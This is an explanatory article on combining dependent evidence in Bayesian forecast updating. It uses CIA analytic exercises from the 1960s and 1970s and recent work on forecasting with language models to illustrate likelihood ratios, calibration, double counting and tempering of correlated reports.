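# Combining many forecast updates over time when the evidence and the technologies are interdependent

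## The basic concepts of updating a forecast

Updating a forecast means revising the stated probability of a future event as new information comes in. The usual method is Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Intelligence analysts tried it on political forecasts in the 1960s, and builders of AI forecasting systems use it now. The rule is simple to state, and most of the difficulty comes from applying it many times to pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

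Take a case from the Cold War. In January 1968 Alexander Dubcek, a liberal, replaced the Soviet favourite at the head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decisions Analysis*, imagined an analyst who had to keep a running probability that the Soviet Union would invade within a year, with only the New York Times to go on. The analyst starts at odds of 1 to 20, and thirteen news items follow. Brezhnev visits Prague. The Soviet commander of the Warsaw Pact forces confers with leaders in Warsaw and East Berlin. The Pact announces exercises on Czechoslovak soil, and the forecast jumps to almost 80%. Then the exercises end, some troops go home, the Soviet press drops its attacks, and by early August the forecast is down to 14%. The attacks resume, and on August 19 the analyst stands at 97%. The invasion came the next day. (The handbook's writers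 chose every number years later, knowing how the story ended, so the 97% is no evidence that the method predicts well.)

Updating the forecast over those months posed two problems. First, the items of evidence overlapped. The exercises announced in May largely explained the commander's talks in April, so the two were not independent signs of an invasion. Barclay and colleagues noticed this but still gave both full weight. Second, the probability of an invasion depended on other things that nobody knew yet, above all how far Dubcek would take his reforms. The analyst started with low odds, believing that Moscow would hardly consider an invasion unless Dubcek made radical changes.

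### Odds and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the forecaster expects an event. Odds express the same expectation as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The prior is the forecaster's probability before looking at a new piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after taking it into account. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

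Write H for the event and E for the item of news. The probability that both occur comes out the same whether one starts from E or from H:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The upright bar reads "given". The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is just as well, since hardly anyone could say how probable a particular news story was overall. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

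P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the item of evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by its probability if the event is not. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which describes a forecasting system built on a language model, gives essentially the same derivation as the 1977 handbook. Its main novelty is that the system takes its prior from a quantitative model, whereas the handbook's analyst used judgement.

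Suppose the prior probability of an event is 20%, and a piece of evidence is three times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. The evidence triples the odds from 1/4 to 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%. The event was unlikely enough at the start that evidence favouring it three to one still leaves it less likely than not, though many people expect a higher number.

How much a piece of evidence changes the odds depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. The handbook's analyst gave Brezhnev's visit to Prague a probability of 0.80 if an invasion was planned and 0.50 if none was. The ratio of 1.6 moved the odds that an invasion was planned from 1:20 to 1:12.5, and probabilities of 0.08 and 0.05 would have had the same effect. This is convenient because the exact wording of a newspaper story has a minute probability under either hypothesis,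 but the ratio of the two probabilities may be easy enough to judge.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the update above becomes −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29, which again corresponds to odds of 0.75. On this scale, an item with a likelihood ratio of 3 always adds 1.10, whatever the starting forecast. On the probability scale, the same item raises a forecast of 20% to 43%, but a forecast of 90% only to 96%.

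Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and when there is little evidence, the forecast depends heavily on it. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, described a 1967 CIA exercise that re-examined evidence from 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The exercise began with odds of 10 to 1 against in January, reached 3 to 1 against by mid-September and came to even odds in the first week of October. The evidence had multiplied the odds in favor by ten. If the analysts had begun at 50 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 5 to 1 against. Zlotnick conceded that starting odds "may be more intuitive than grounded in evidence", and thought that an analyst in this position could perhaps do no better than report how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

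### Conditional independence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several items of evidence gives the correct combined ratio if the items are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one item does not change the probability of seeing another.

Suppose two neighbours each tell you whether the bakery was open yesterday. It opens on half of all days, each neighbour remembers correctly nine times in ten, and they have not talked to each other. Before you hear anything, the chance that the second neighbour will say "open" is 50%. Once the first has said "open", that chance rises to 82%, so the two reports are strongly correlated. But if you had seen for yourself that the bakery was open, the chance would be 90% whatever the first neighbour said. The reports are correlated only because both depend on whether the bakery was open. If the second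 neighbour merely repeated the first, the reports would still be correlated after you knew the truth, and the second would add no information.

Weak evidence adds up quickly when the pieces are conditionally independent. Zlotnick illustrated this with a gambler who draws poker chips from one of two boxes, without knowing which, and puts each chip back. One box is 60% red and the other is 40% red. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red box by 3/2 and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3, so 12 reds and 8 blues leave a surplus of four reds and odds of about 5 to 1. With 56 reds and 44 blues, the odds are about 130 to 1. Students in experiments at the University of Michigan gave much lower odds. In a version with news scenarios instead of chips, people whose own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war hypothesis typically said 2 to 1. Zlotnick took this for excessive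 caution. It clearly is with chips, but some of the caution may be justified with news, because news items are seldom independent in the way that draws from a box are.

Reports can be partly dependent, falling between independent evidence and exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses a task in which each original report about a hidden yes-or-no fact is right 65% of the time, and whether one original report is right has a correlation of 0.30 with whether another from the same source is right. For a given true answer, if the first report is right, the chance that the second is also right rises from 65% to 75.5%. The second report still adds some evidence, but less than a report from a new source would. A verbatim copy of the first report adds none, so treating it as new evidence is double counting.

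Conditional independence can also fail when no two reporters share a source, and this failure is easier to miss. In 1968, "no invasion" covered at least two situations: Moscow could be relaxed, or it could be bluffing to frighten Prague. A bluff produces exercises and hostile articles together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow is bluffing in 20% of the no-invasion cases. Exercises and hostile articles each have a probability of 80% if Moscow is bluffing or planning to invade and 10% if it is relaxed, and the two signs are independent within each of these three situations. Each sign then has a probability of 24% without an invasion, so its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.24, or 3.3, and multiplying the two ratios gives 11. The correct ratio for the pair is 0.64/0.136, or 4.7. Multiplying overstates the evidence, even though both reports are accurate, because the "no invasion" hypothesis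 combines situations in which the signs have different probabilities.

The exact rule for any set of items, dependent or not, is to assess each item given those already counted. For the second item, the forecaster estimates its probability given that the first has appeared, once assuming the event is coming and once assuming it is not. In the bluff example, the ratio of these two probabilities is 1.4, not 3.3. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a language model estimate likelihoods conditional on the earlier evidence, because a plain product over-counts dependent observations. *LEAP* (2026), another method for forecasting with language models, adopts conditional independence as a working assumption and groups dependent items before combining them. Both approaches require a person or model to judge how much the items overlap, because the formula does not determine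 this.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts say they will, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. You can't tell from a single invasion whether 97% was the right probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

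A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

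For the forecaster who moved from 20% to 43%, the new forecast scores (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32, if the event happens, which is better than the 0.64 the old one would have scored. If the event does not happen, the new forecast scores 0.18, which is worse than the old one's 0.04. The update can therefore worsen the score on any single question. But if 43% is the right probability given the evidence, the expected score is 0.25 for the forecaster who moved and 0.30 for one who stayed at 20%. No other forecast has a better expected score than 43%, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe.

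Brier gave an example of ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. On the scale used above, the forecasts scored 0.095, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Differences among good forecasters are far smaller. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accuracy) scored 0.081 as of October 2025 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with humans, and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. That gap of 0.02 has probably closed since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, placed several newer systems level with the superforecasters, though it compared them with human forecasts from 2024.

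### Dependent evidence and dependent outcomes

Dependence between items of evidence concerns how the forecaster learns about an event, and it can arise even when there is only one event to forecast. For example, two newspapers may quote the same official, or two signs may have the same hidden cause. Giving such overlapping items less weight helps keep the forecast from moving too far.

Outcomes can depend on each other even if every report about them is independent and flawless. For example, whether Dubcek pressed on with his reforms affected the probability that Soviet tanks would cross the border. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose radical reform has a 50% chance, and invasion has a 9% chance if the reforms go ahead and a 0.5% chance if they do not. The overall chance of invasion is then 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or 4.75%, almost exactly the analyst's 1 to 20. News that the reforms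 are going ahead nearly doubles the forecast to 9%, even with no new reports about the Soviet army. The chance of both reform and invasion is 4.5%, but multiplying the two separate forecasts gives only 2.4%. Giving the evidence less weight would not correct that error. The forecaster needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of outcomes.

Forecasters can look for links between events by asking conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The answers need careful interpretation because two outcomes can be correlated without either causing the other.

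The two kinds of dependence often occur together, and a forecaster who has accounted for one may overlook the other. Even when separate teams measure two technologies with separate data, so that their reports share no errors, progress in one technology may still drive progress in the other.

### Trajectories

Many questions about technology concern a measured quantity that changes over time. A trajectory is the path of that quantity, and yes-or-no questions are often about whether it will cross some level before a deadline.

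Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building an AI model, has the clearest trajectory of the three that matter most here. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for the period since 2020. At 5-fold growth, frontier training compute would reach ten times today's level in about 17 months. It would take about 15 months at 6-fold growth and about 20 at 4-fold, so even this seemingly narrow interval leaves open whether compute will reach that level within 18 months.

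A trend's growth rate can also change. Part of the growth in compute came from longer training runs, but Epoch AI expects that runs will reach about nine months around 2027 and that longer ones won't make economic sense. Growth could slow after that unless developers use more chips to make up the difference.

The second trajectory is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. Researchers can estimate compute from chips and running time, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models.

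Safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is the hardest of the three to graph. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found that the yearly number of safety papers rose more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2026, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. But more papers do not necessarily make AI systems proportionally safer, so a forecaster who wants to know whether safety methods will be ready by a given date has to track some other quantity.

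## Turning news items into likelihood ratios and adding them up

A forecaster seldom receives evidence with a likelihood ratio attached. The news brings measurements, rumours and speeches, and the forecaster has to judge a ratio for each. Combining the ratios is the easy part. When the items are conditionally independent, the log-odds after any number of them equal the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of each likelihood ratio (LR):

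log-odds after n items = prior log-odds + ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₙ

Suppose a forecaster gives a chip factory a 10% chance of opening this year, and four pieces of news follow.

| News | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prior) | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Machines arrive at the site | 3 | +1.10 | 25% |
| The firm advertises for technicians | 1.5 | +0.41 | 33% |
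| A supplier announces a delay | 0.5 | −0.69 | 20% |
| The power company connects the site | 2 | +0.69 | 33% |

The delay and the power connection cancel exactly. The four items lead to 33% in any order, so the latest news has no more influence than it would have had a month earlier. (The machines and the job adverts may both follow from one decision to hurry, and then they would deserve less than full weight.)

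### Measurements

A measurement makes some values of a quantity more believable and others less. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some technological capability doubles every 7 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and a new study puts the figure at 4 months, with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented too. If normal curves describe both uncertainties, the forecaster should average the two figures and weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The prior has a precision of 1/4 and the study has a precision of 1:

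new estimate = (0.25 × 7 + 1 × 4) / (0.25 + 1) = 4.6 months

new standard deviation = 1 / √(0.25 + 1) = 0.89 months

The study is four times as precise as the prior, so the new estimate lies four-fifths of the way from 7 to 4.

This is still Bayes' rule, with a likelihood ratio for every pair of possible values. The study is about 90 times as likely to come out at 4 if the true figure is 4 as if it is 7. The forecaster can also use the two curves to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the doubling time is below 5 months. The chance of that rises from 16% to 67%, as it would after a single item with a likelihood ratio of about 11.

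The strength of the evidence from a measurement depends on the measurement's error. In *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Navy, Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) considered an object that was equally likely to be 50 or 60 feet long and was measured at 53 feet. With an error variance of 5, the likelihood ratio is 55 to 1 in favour of the shorter length, which gives it a probability of 98%. With a variance of 25, the same measurement would give a ratio of only 2.2 to 1.

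The formula can be dangerously overconfident because it gives a new standard deviation of 0.89 whatever the study finds. If the study had put the doubling time at 15 months, the formula would return 13.4 months with the same narrow error. But the gap between the prior and the study would then be 3.6 times their combined standard deviation. A sensible forecaster would conclude that at least one of the two stated errors was too small, and would become less sure.

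### Reports that may be false

Most political news comes through somebody who may be wrong, so the forecaster has to average over whether the reported event happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would call up its reserves with probability 0.6 if it planned an attack and 0.1 if it did not. Seeing the call-up at first hand would give a ratio of 6. Now suppose the news comes from a source who reports a call-up with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.2 when there is none:

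P(report | attack) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(report | no attack) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The ratio falls from 6 to 0.56/0.26, or 2.15.

False alarms lower the ratio more than missed call-ups do. A source who never missed a call-up but still raised false alarms 20% of the time would raise the ratio only to 2.4, while one who still missed a fifth of the call-ups but cut false alarms to 2% would raise it to 5.0. It therefore makes sense to check how often a source reports things that did not happen before asking how much the source knows.

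Zlotnick used a shortcut in the CIA's Cuban missile exercise. He rated each item's reliability, meaning the probability that the report was true, and raised the likelihood ratio to that power, which multiplies the log ratio by the rating. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow had a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a rating of 0.8, so they lowered the odds on missiles by 14%. Another item was a second-hand remark, attributed in one account to Che Guevara, that Cuba would soon be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. It had a ratio of 1.5 and a rating of 0.5, so it raised the odds by 22%. Together, the two items raised the odds by only about 6%.

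Zlotnick offered the exponent only for reports with no fact behind them, and said that a source who confuses one event with another requires more complicated mathematics. The rating is also hard to set. In the call-up example, the report has an 86% chance of being true if an attack is coming and a 31% chance if it is not, so no single rating is right under both hypotheses. An analyst who doubts the hypothesis will tend to rate the report low, and the low rating will then seem to justify the doubt.

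Zlotnick saw this danger in the refugees' stories of missiles near Havana. He advised analysts to judge how much more likely such stories were to appear if the Soviet Union was about to ship missiles than if it was not, regardless of whether the stories were true. Aerial photographs had confirmed none of the 200 or more missile reports from before 1962, which suggests that such stories were common even when there were no missiles.

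### Impressions and Jeffrey conditioning

Sometimes the forecaster cannot say what the evidence was. An analyst listens to a speech and comes away more convinced that the speaker is angry, but can't name the word or gesture that showed it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. The forecaster states the new probability of E (here, that the leader is angry) directly and leaves the probabilities that depend on E as they were:

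new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

Suppose an attack has a 40% chance if the leader is angry and a 10% chance if he is calm. If the speech raises the probability that he is angry from 30% to 70%, the probability of an attack rises from 19% to 31%. If the speech had made the analyst certain that the leader was angry, the rule would give 40%, the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

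The rule works only if the speech doesn't change the 40% or the 10%. But if the leader seemed angry with his own generals rather than with the neighbouring country, the 40% would be too high. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that ordinary conditioning has the same limitation, because people who learn that a statement is true can also learn how it came to be true. He develops a more general rule that lets both probabilities change.

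The order of updates can also matter. A forecaster who puts the probability that a leader is angry at 70% after one impression and at 40% after the next ends at 40%, but would end at 70% if the impressions came in the reverse order. Order also matters for judgements about two correlated matters. If angry leaders tend to move troops, setting a new probability for troop movements shifts the probability of anger away from the figure the forecaster has just chosen, so the final probabilities match only the later judgement. Order stops mattering if the two matters are independent, or if the analyst reports each impression as a factor ("this speech should double the odds that he is angry") instead of a final probability.

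Confusing factors with final probabilities can badly distort a forecast. Blunt and colleagues showed this with a formula by Dodson, another writer on military information systems, that has the same form as Jeffrey's. In their example, an object has a 90% chance of being type 1 and a 10% chance of being type 2, and its colour would show which. An observer looks and reports that the colour could be either, 50–50. Dodson's formula then cuts the probability of type 1 from 90% to 50%, even though the observer learned nothing. The observer based the 50–50 only on the glimpse, without taking the 90% into account. Blunt and colleagues treated the report as coming from someone who had started with equal probabilities, which makes it a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the forecast at 90%.

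### The CIA's trials

The CIA began studying Bayesian methods in 1967. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a test programme in which a computer stored the current odds and the analysts supplied only likelihood ratios, so they didn't have to defend their earlier forecasts. The method was still hard to test. Researchers can replay an old crisis, but they know how it ended, and this may influence their ratios. A live test avoids hindsight, but the status quo usually continues, so most live tests show only how the method performs when nothing changes.

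Fisk reported a live test of this kind in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices gave probabilities of an attack in September that ranged from 20% to 85%. Every week after that, each analyst made two forecasts. For the intuitive forecast, the analyst read the available intelligence and stated a probability. For the Bayesian forecast, the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then judged whether each event had really occurred, and how probable it was if an attack was coming and if one was not. That analyst's Bayesian forecast from the week before was then updated with these judgements, using a version of Bayes' rule.

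The attack did not happen, so lower forecasts were more accurate. The Bayesian forecast was always lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%. This is weak evidence for the method, because all six analysts were forecasting the same event, and a procedure that lowered every forecast regardless of the news would have done better. Fisk also defined the hypothesis in one place as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities and in another as a nuclear attack on China, so the analysts may not all have been judging the same thing.

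Fisk was impressed by the method's record of how each analyst judged the evidence, though he did not claim that it produced better forecasts. When the Soviet premier, Kosygin, visited Peking that September, one analyst treated the visit as irrelevant and another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the experiment, analysts who disagreed had accused each other of overlooking facts, and nobody could check whether they had.

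Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series of regular reports that the CIA's Office of Political Research coordinated between 1974 and 1976, on the likelihood of a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war. The Arab-Israeli series used four hypotheses about the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian repudiation of the disengagement agreement. Each analyst began with probabilities that added up to 100%, and usually gave between 70% and 95% to no major hostilities.

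On the first day of each round, the analysts sent in every relevant item they had seen, summarised in a sentence or two. A coordinator merged the items and sent everyone the full list the same day, without the contributors' names. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had judged how probable each item was under each hypothesis. If two items seemed to overlap, the analyst rated only one. Each analyst's forecast was then updated separately using Bayes' rule. Map-making and printing took two more days. Readers received the items, a paragraph or two on the main trends, and a chart showing a central estimate and the range of disagreement around it.

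Schweitzer illustrated the calculation with a radio report that Israel's finance minister had described the country's economic situation as one of war and scarcity. An analyst who gives an Israeli attack on Syria a 10% chance might think this remark 99% probable if Israel is planning one and 80% probable if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.24, which raises the forecast to 12%. Eleven such remarks, which a finance minister could easily make in a bad year, would raise the forecast from 10% to above 50% if each were counted as independent.

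None of the hostilities considered in the three series happened while the reports were running. Schweitzer said that the calculated forecasts moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, but he acknowledged that this could not show whether the calculations would have given warning of a war. The Vietnam series covered the dry season of 1974, a year before South Vietnam collapsed.

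### Why people move less than their own ratios imply

Much of the case for combining evidence by formula came from the University of Michigan experiments in which people gave odds of 2 to 1 for war when their own likelihood ratios implied 19 to 1. Psychologists call this underreaction conservatism. If the subjects began at even odds, they moved only about a quarter of the way to 19 to 1 on the log-odds scale. Zlotnick also reported a version in which the evidence pointed to peace. The calculation again gave 19 to 1, but the subjects said about 6 to 1, three-fifths of the way. General caution would have held them back equally in both directions, so they may also have thought peace more likely from the start.

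The psychologist Ward Edwards designed a system to get round this caution. People estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of data, and a computer combines them (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968, *Probabilistic information processing systems*). *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) reports a large simulation in which this system was at least twice as efficient as the best of three rival arrangements. The simulation had no objectively correct odds, so it could not show how close any of the four arrangements came to the right answer. In a smaller experiment that did have correct odds, the system did far better than people who stated the odds directly, though its odds were sometimes too extreme.

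In *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965) found the opposite error. Their subjects, who diagnosed simulated military threats, gave higher probabilities than the data justified, especially in an experiment that varied how faithful the incoming reports were. People may well make too little of solid evidence and too much of shaky evidence, so it would be a mistake to correct for conservatism by making every forecast more extreme.

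A gap between someone's stated odds and the calculated odds can also mean that the ratios are wrong. Blunt and colleagues gave an experienced analyst identification problems with 14 possible answers and gave a computer the analyst's own conditional probabilities. In one run, after 17 pieces of information, the analyst put 43% on the leading answer and the computer put 99%, a gap that looks like extreme conservatism. But when the researchers questioned the analyst about other runs, they found that he had not been working from the numbers he had given them. He had said that all 14 answers were equally likely at the outset, which turned out to be untrue. Correcting the priors in one problem turned a 62–38 lead for one answer into a 78–22 lead for its rival. Another disagreement disappeared once he mentioned that he doubted one of the inputs.

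### Catch-all hypotheses

Zlotnick explained why an analyst may see troops moving towards a border as only weak evidence of a coming invasion, even though the movement looks like strong evidence in hindsight. "No invasion" is a catch-all hypothesis that covers both a quiet border and heavy pressure that stops just short of war. By the time the troops move, earlier threats have almost ruled out a quiet border, and a country applying heavy pressure would move its troops too. The troop movement is then nearly as likely without an invasion as with one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

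In the invented 1968 bluff example, Moscow was bluffing in 20% of the no-invasion cases. The first two warning signs had likelihood ratios of 3.3 and 1.4, and a third would have a ratio of only 1.05. However many signs follow, the product of their ratios can never exceed 5, which is one divided by the 20% share of bluffs. An analyst who starts at odds of 1 to 20 can therefore never get past 1 to 4, or 20%, on evidence that a bluff would also produce. To go higher, the analyst needs evidence that a bluffing government would be unlikely to produce, such as expensive preparations that no outsider is meant to see.

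The analyst is reasoning soundly if the 20% was a prior judgement. But someone who thinks of bluffing only after the troops have moved can give it whatever share makes the movement unsurprising, and any evidence for an invasion could be explained away like that. Writing down the main versions of "nothing will happen" at the start, with a probability for each, makes this harder.

### Causal evidence

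During 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick pointed out that Kennedy presumably hoped to make a shipment less likely. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically would instead raise the probability of a shipment, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. Soviet actions reflect Soviet policy, but the warnings mattered mainly because they might change that policy.

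In principle, Bayes' rule can handle this, because a likelihood ratio covers both effects. An invented example shows that the effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Moscow is inclined to send missiles. Kennedy issues a warning with probability 80% if it is and 20% if it is not. If Moscow is inclined, it sends missiles 90% of the time without a warning and 30% of the time with one. If it is not inclined, it never sends them. The chance of a shipment is 8.4% before we know whether Kennedy has issued a warning, and 15% after we learn that he has. The warning makes an inclined Moscow two-thirds less likely to send missiles, but the forecast still rises because the warning also raises the probability that Moscow is inclined from 20% to 50%.

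An analyst who has already read the intelligence that worried Kennedy learns nothing new about Moscow's inclination from the warning, so only the deterrent effect remains and the forecast should fall. The right likelihood ratio for the same speech therefore depends on what the forecaster has already counted. Zlotnick advised analysts to skip the usual question and ask, "If the odds had been even before the warning, what would they be now?" An answer of 2 to 3 implies a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Zlotnick admitted that this shortcut went against the spirit of the method, because the analyst is once again judging the hypothesis directly.

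### Zero probabilities and manipulation

An analyst who declares an item impossible under some hypothesis gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. On the log-odds scale, the item adds minus infinity. Schweitzer's remedy was to replace every zero with a very small number, but the choice of number affects how much evidence is needed to reverse the item's effect. Suppose the item has a probability of 50% under the rival hypothesis. If the analyst replaces the zero with 1%, four independent items that each favor the first hypothesis by a ratio of 3 are enough. With 0.1%, it takes six, which may be more than arrive in a quiet month.

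Schweitzer also found that some analysts chose their ratings to push the forecast where they wanted it. This was rare, and it happened in the early studies, when the chart identified each analyst's line. The office made those lines anonymous and gave the analysts a separate chart, with names, for their hunches, so they could take a public position without affecting the calculation. Edwards tested a related precaution, hiding the current forecast from the people judging the likelihood ratios, and his data suggested that this might be better.

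### When every hypothesis is false

Schweitzer admitted that his four hypotheses did not cover everything that could happen in the Middle East, but the analysts' probabilities still had to add up to 100%. Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so if all of them are false, it still moves probability towards whichever one fits the evidence best.

Blunt and colleagues warned about a case in which an item has a probability of 0.1% under one hypothesis and 0.01% under another. The item is surprising under either, so a person would wonder whether both hypotheses were wrong, but the calculation uses only the ratio of 10. From even odds, one such item raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis to 91%, and four raise it to 99.99%.

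More data can make this worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the forecaster considers only two possibilities, a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 for the fair coin, a probability of 99.98%. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the forecaster is practically certain the coin is fair, even though 600 heads is more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected from a fair coin.

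Adding a vaguer hypothesis helps if there is enough data. The forecaster could also consider "some other coin", with every rate of heads equally likely. After 100 tosses, the data barely distinguish this hypothesis from the fair coin, but after 1,000 they favour it by about 20 million to one. The forecaster can calculate how probable the tosses are under "some other coin", but nobody can say how probable a news story would be under an explanation that nobody has thought of. Blunt and colleagues left open whether a run of odd inputs would prompt their analyst to think of a new answer. The best a forecaster can do is record how probable each item was under the leading hypothesis, as well as its likelihood ratio, and start looking for a missing explanation when several improbable items arrive in a row.

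## Reports that share a source

Ten independent remarks like the Israeli finance minister's in Schweitzer's example, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, would raise the forecast of an attack from 10% to 49%. But a minister who complains about the economy in ten speeches is mostly repeating himself, so the forecast should rise much less.

Assessing each item given those already counted, for any number of items, means applying the chain rule of probability:

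P(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁, H)

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio for each item, conditional on the items before it:

LRₖ = P(Eₖ | E₁, …, Eₖ₋₁, H) / P(Eₖ | E₁, …, Eₖ₋₁, not H)

The product of these ratios is exact however the reports are related, and it is the same whatever order they arrive in. The order does affect how much each report counts, because the first counts in full and later ones from the same source usually count for less.

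*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* uses a task in which reports are 65% reliable and have a correlation of 0.30 within a source. If three reports from one source are all "yes", the first has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Given the first report, the second is "yes" with probability 75.5% if the true answer is yes and 54.5% if it is no, because a source that has misled one reporter has probably misled the next. The second report's ratio is therefore 1.39, and the third's, given the first two, is 1.11. Together the three reports multiply the odds by 2.9, which raises a 50% forecast to 74%. A forecaster who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 1.86 three times, for a total of 6.4, and ends at 86%.

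### The effective number of items

Judging the tenth remark in the light of the other nine is hard work, and there is a shortcut if we are willing to simplify. Suppose the reports are n numerical estimates of the same quantity. Their errors follow normal curves with the same variance v, and any two errors have the same correlation r. The variance of the average then consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

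variance of the average = [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of items:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth m = 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As the number of reports n grows, m approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the normal case and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

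The same formula tells the forecaster how far to shrink a sum of log likelihood ratios. Suppose H puts the quantity at a and "not H" puts it at b. The log likelihood ratio of the average is then

(a − b) × (average − midpoint of a and b) / variance of the average

A forecaster who ignores the correlation divides by v/n, which is too small by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. This makes the sum of the log ratios too large by the same factor, so the sum should be multiplied by 1/[1 + (n − 1)r]. This correction is called tempering. Zlotnick's reliability exponent is the same operation, applied to doubtful reports rather than overlapping ones.

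For the finance minister's ten remarks, the factor is 1/5.5, or 0.18. It reduces the sum of the logs from 2.15 to 0.39, which gives a combined ratio of 1.48 and raises the forecast from 10% to 14%.

The correlation of 0.5 was a guess, but the forecast doesn't depend much on it. A correlation of 0.2 would give 19%, and 0.8 would give 13%. Assuming zero correlation would give 49%, so a rough guess is much better than ignoring the correlation. If two ministers had made five remarks each, and one minister's remarks were independent of the other's, the forecaster could apply the formula to each group and add the results. Each group would be worth 1.7 remarks, and the forecast would be 19%.

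Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, splits each report's error into a part that comes from the source and a part that the reporter adds. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many.) The correlation r is the source's share of the error variance. Extra reports average out the reporters' mistakes, but they can't reduce the source's own error. If the reporters also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, r is higher still.

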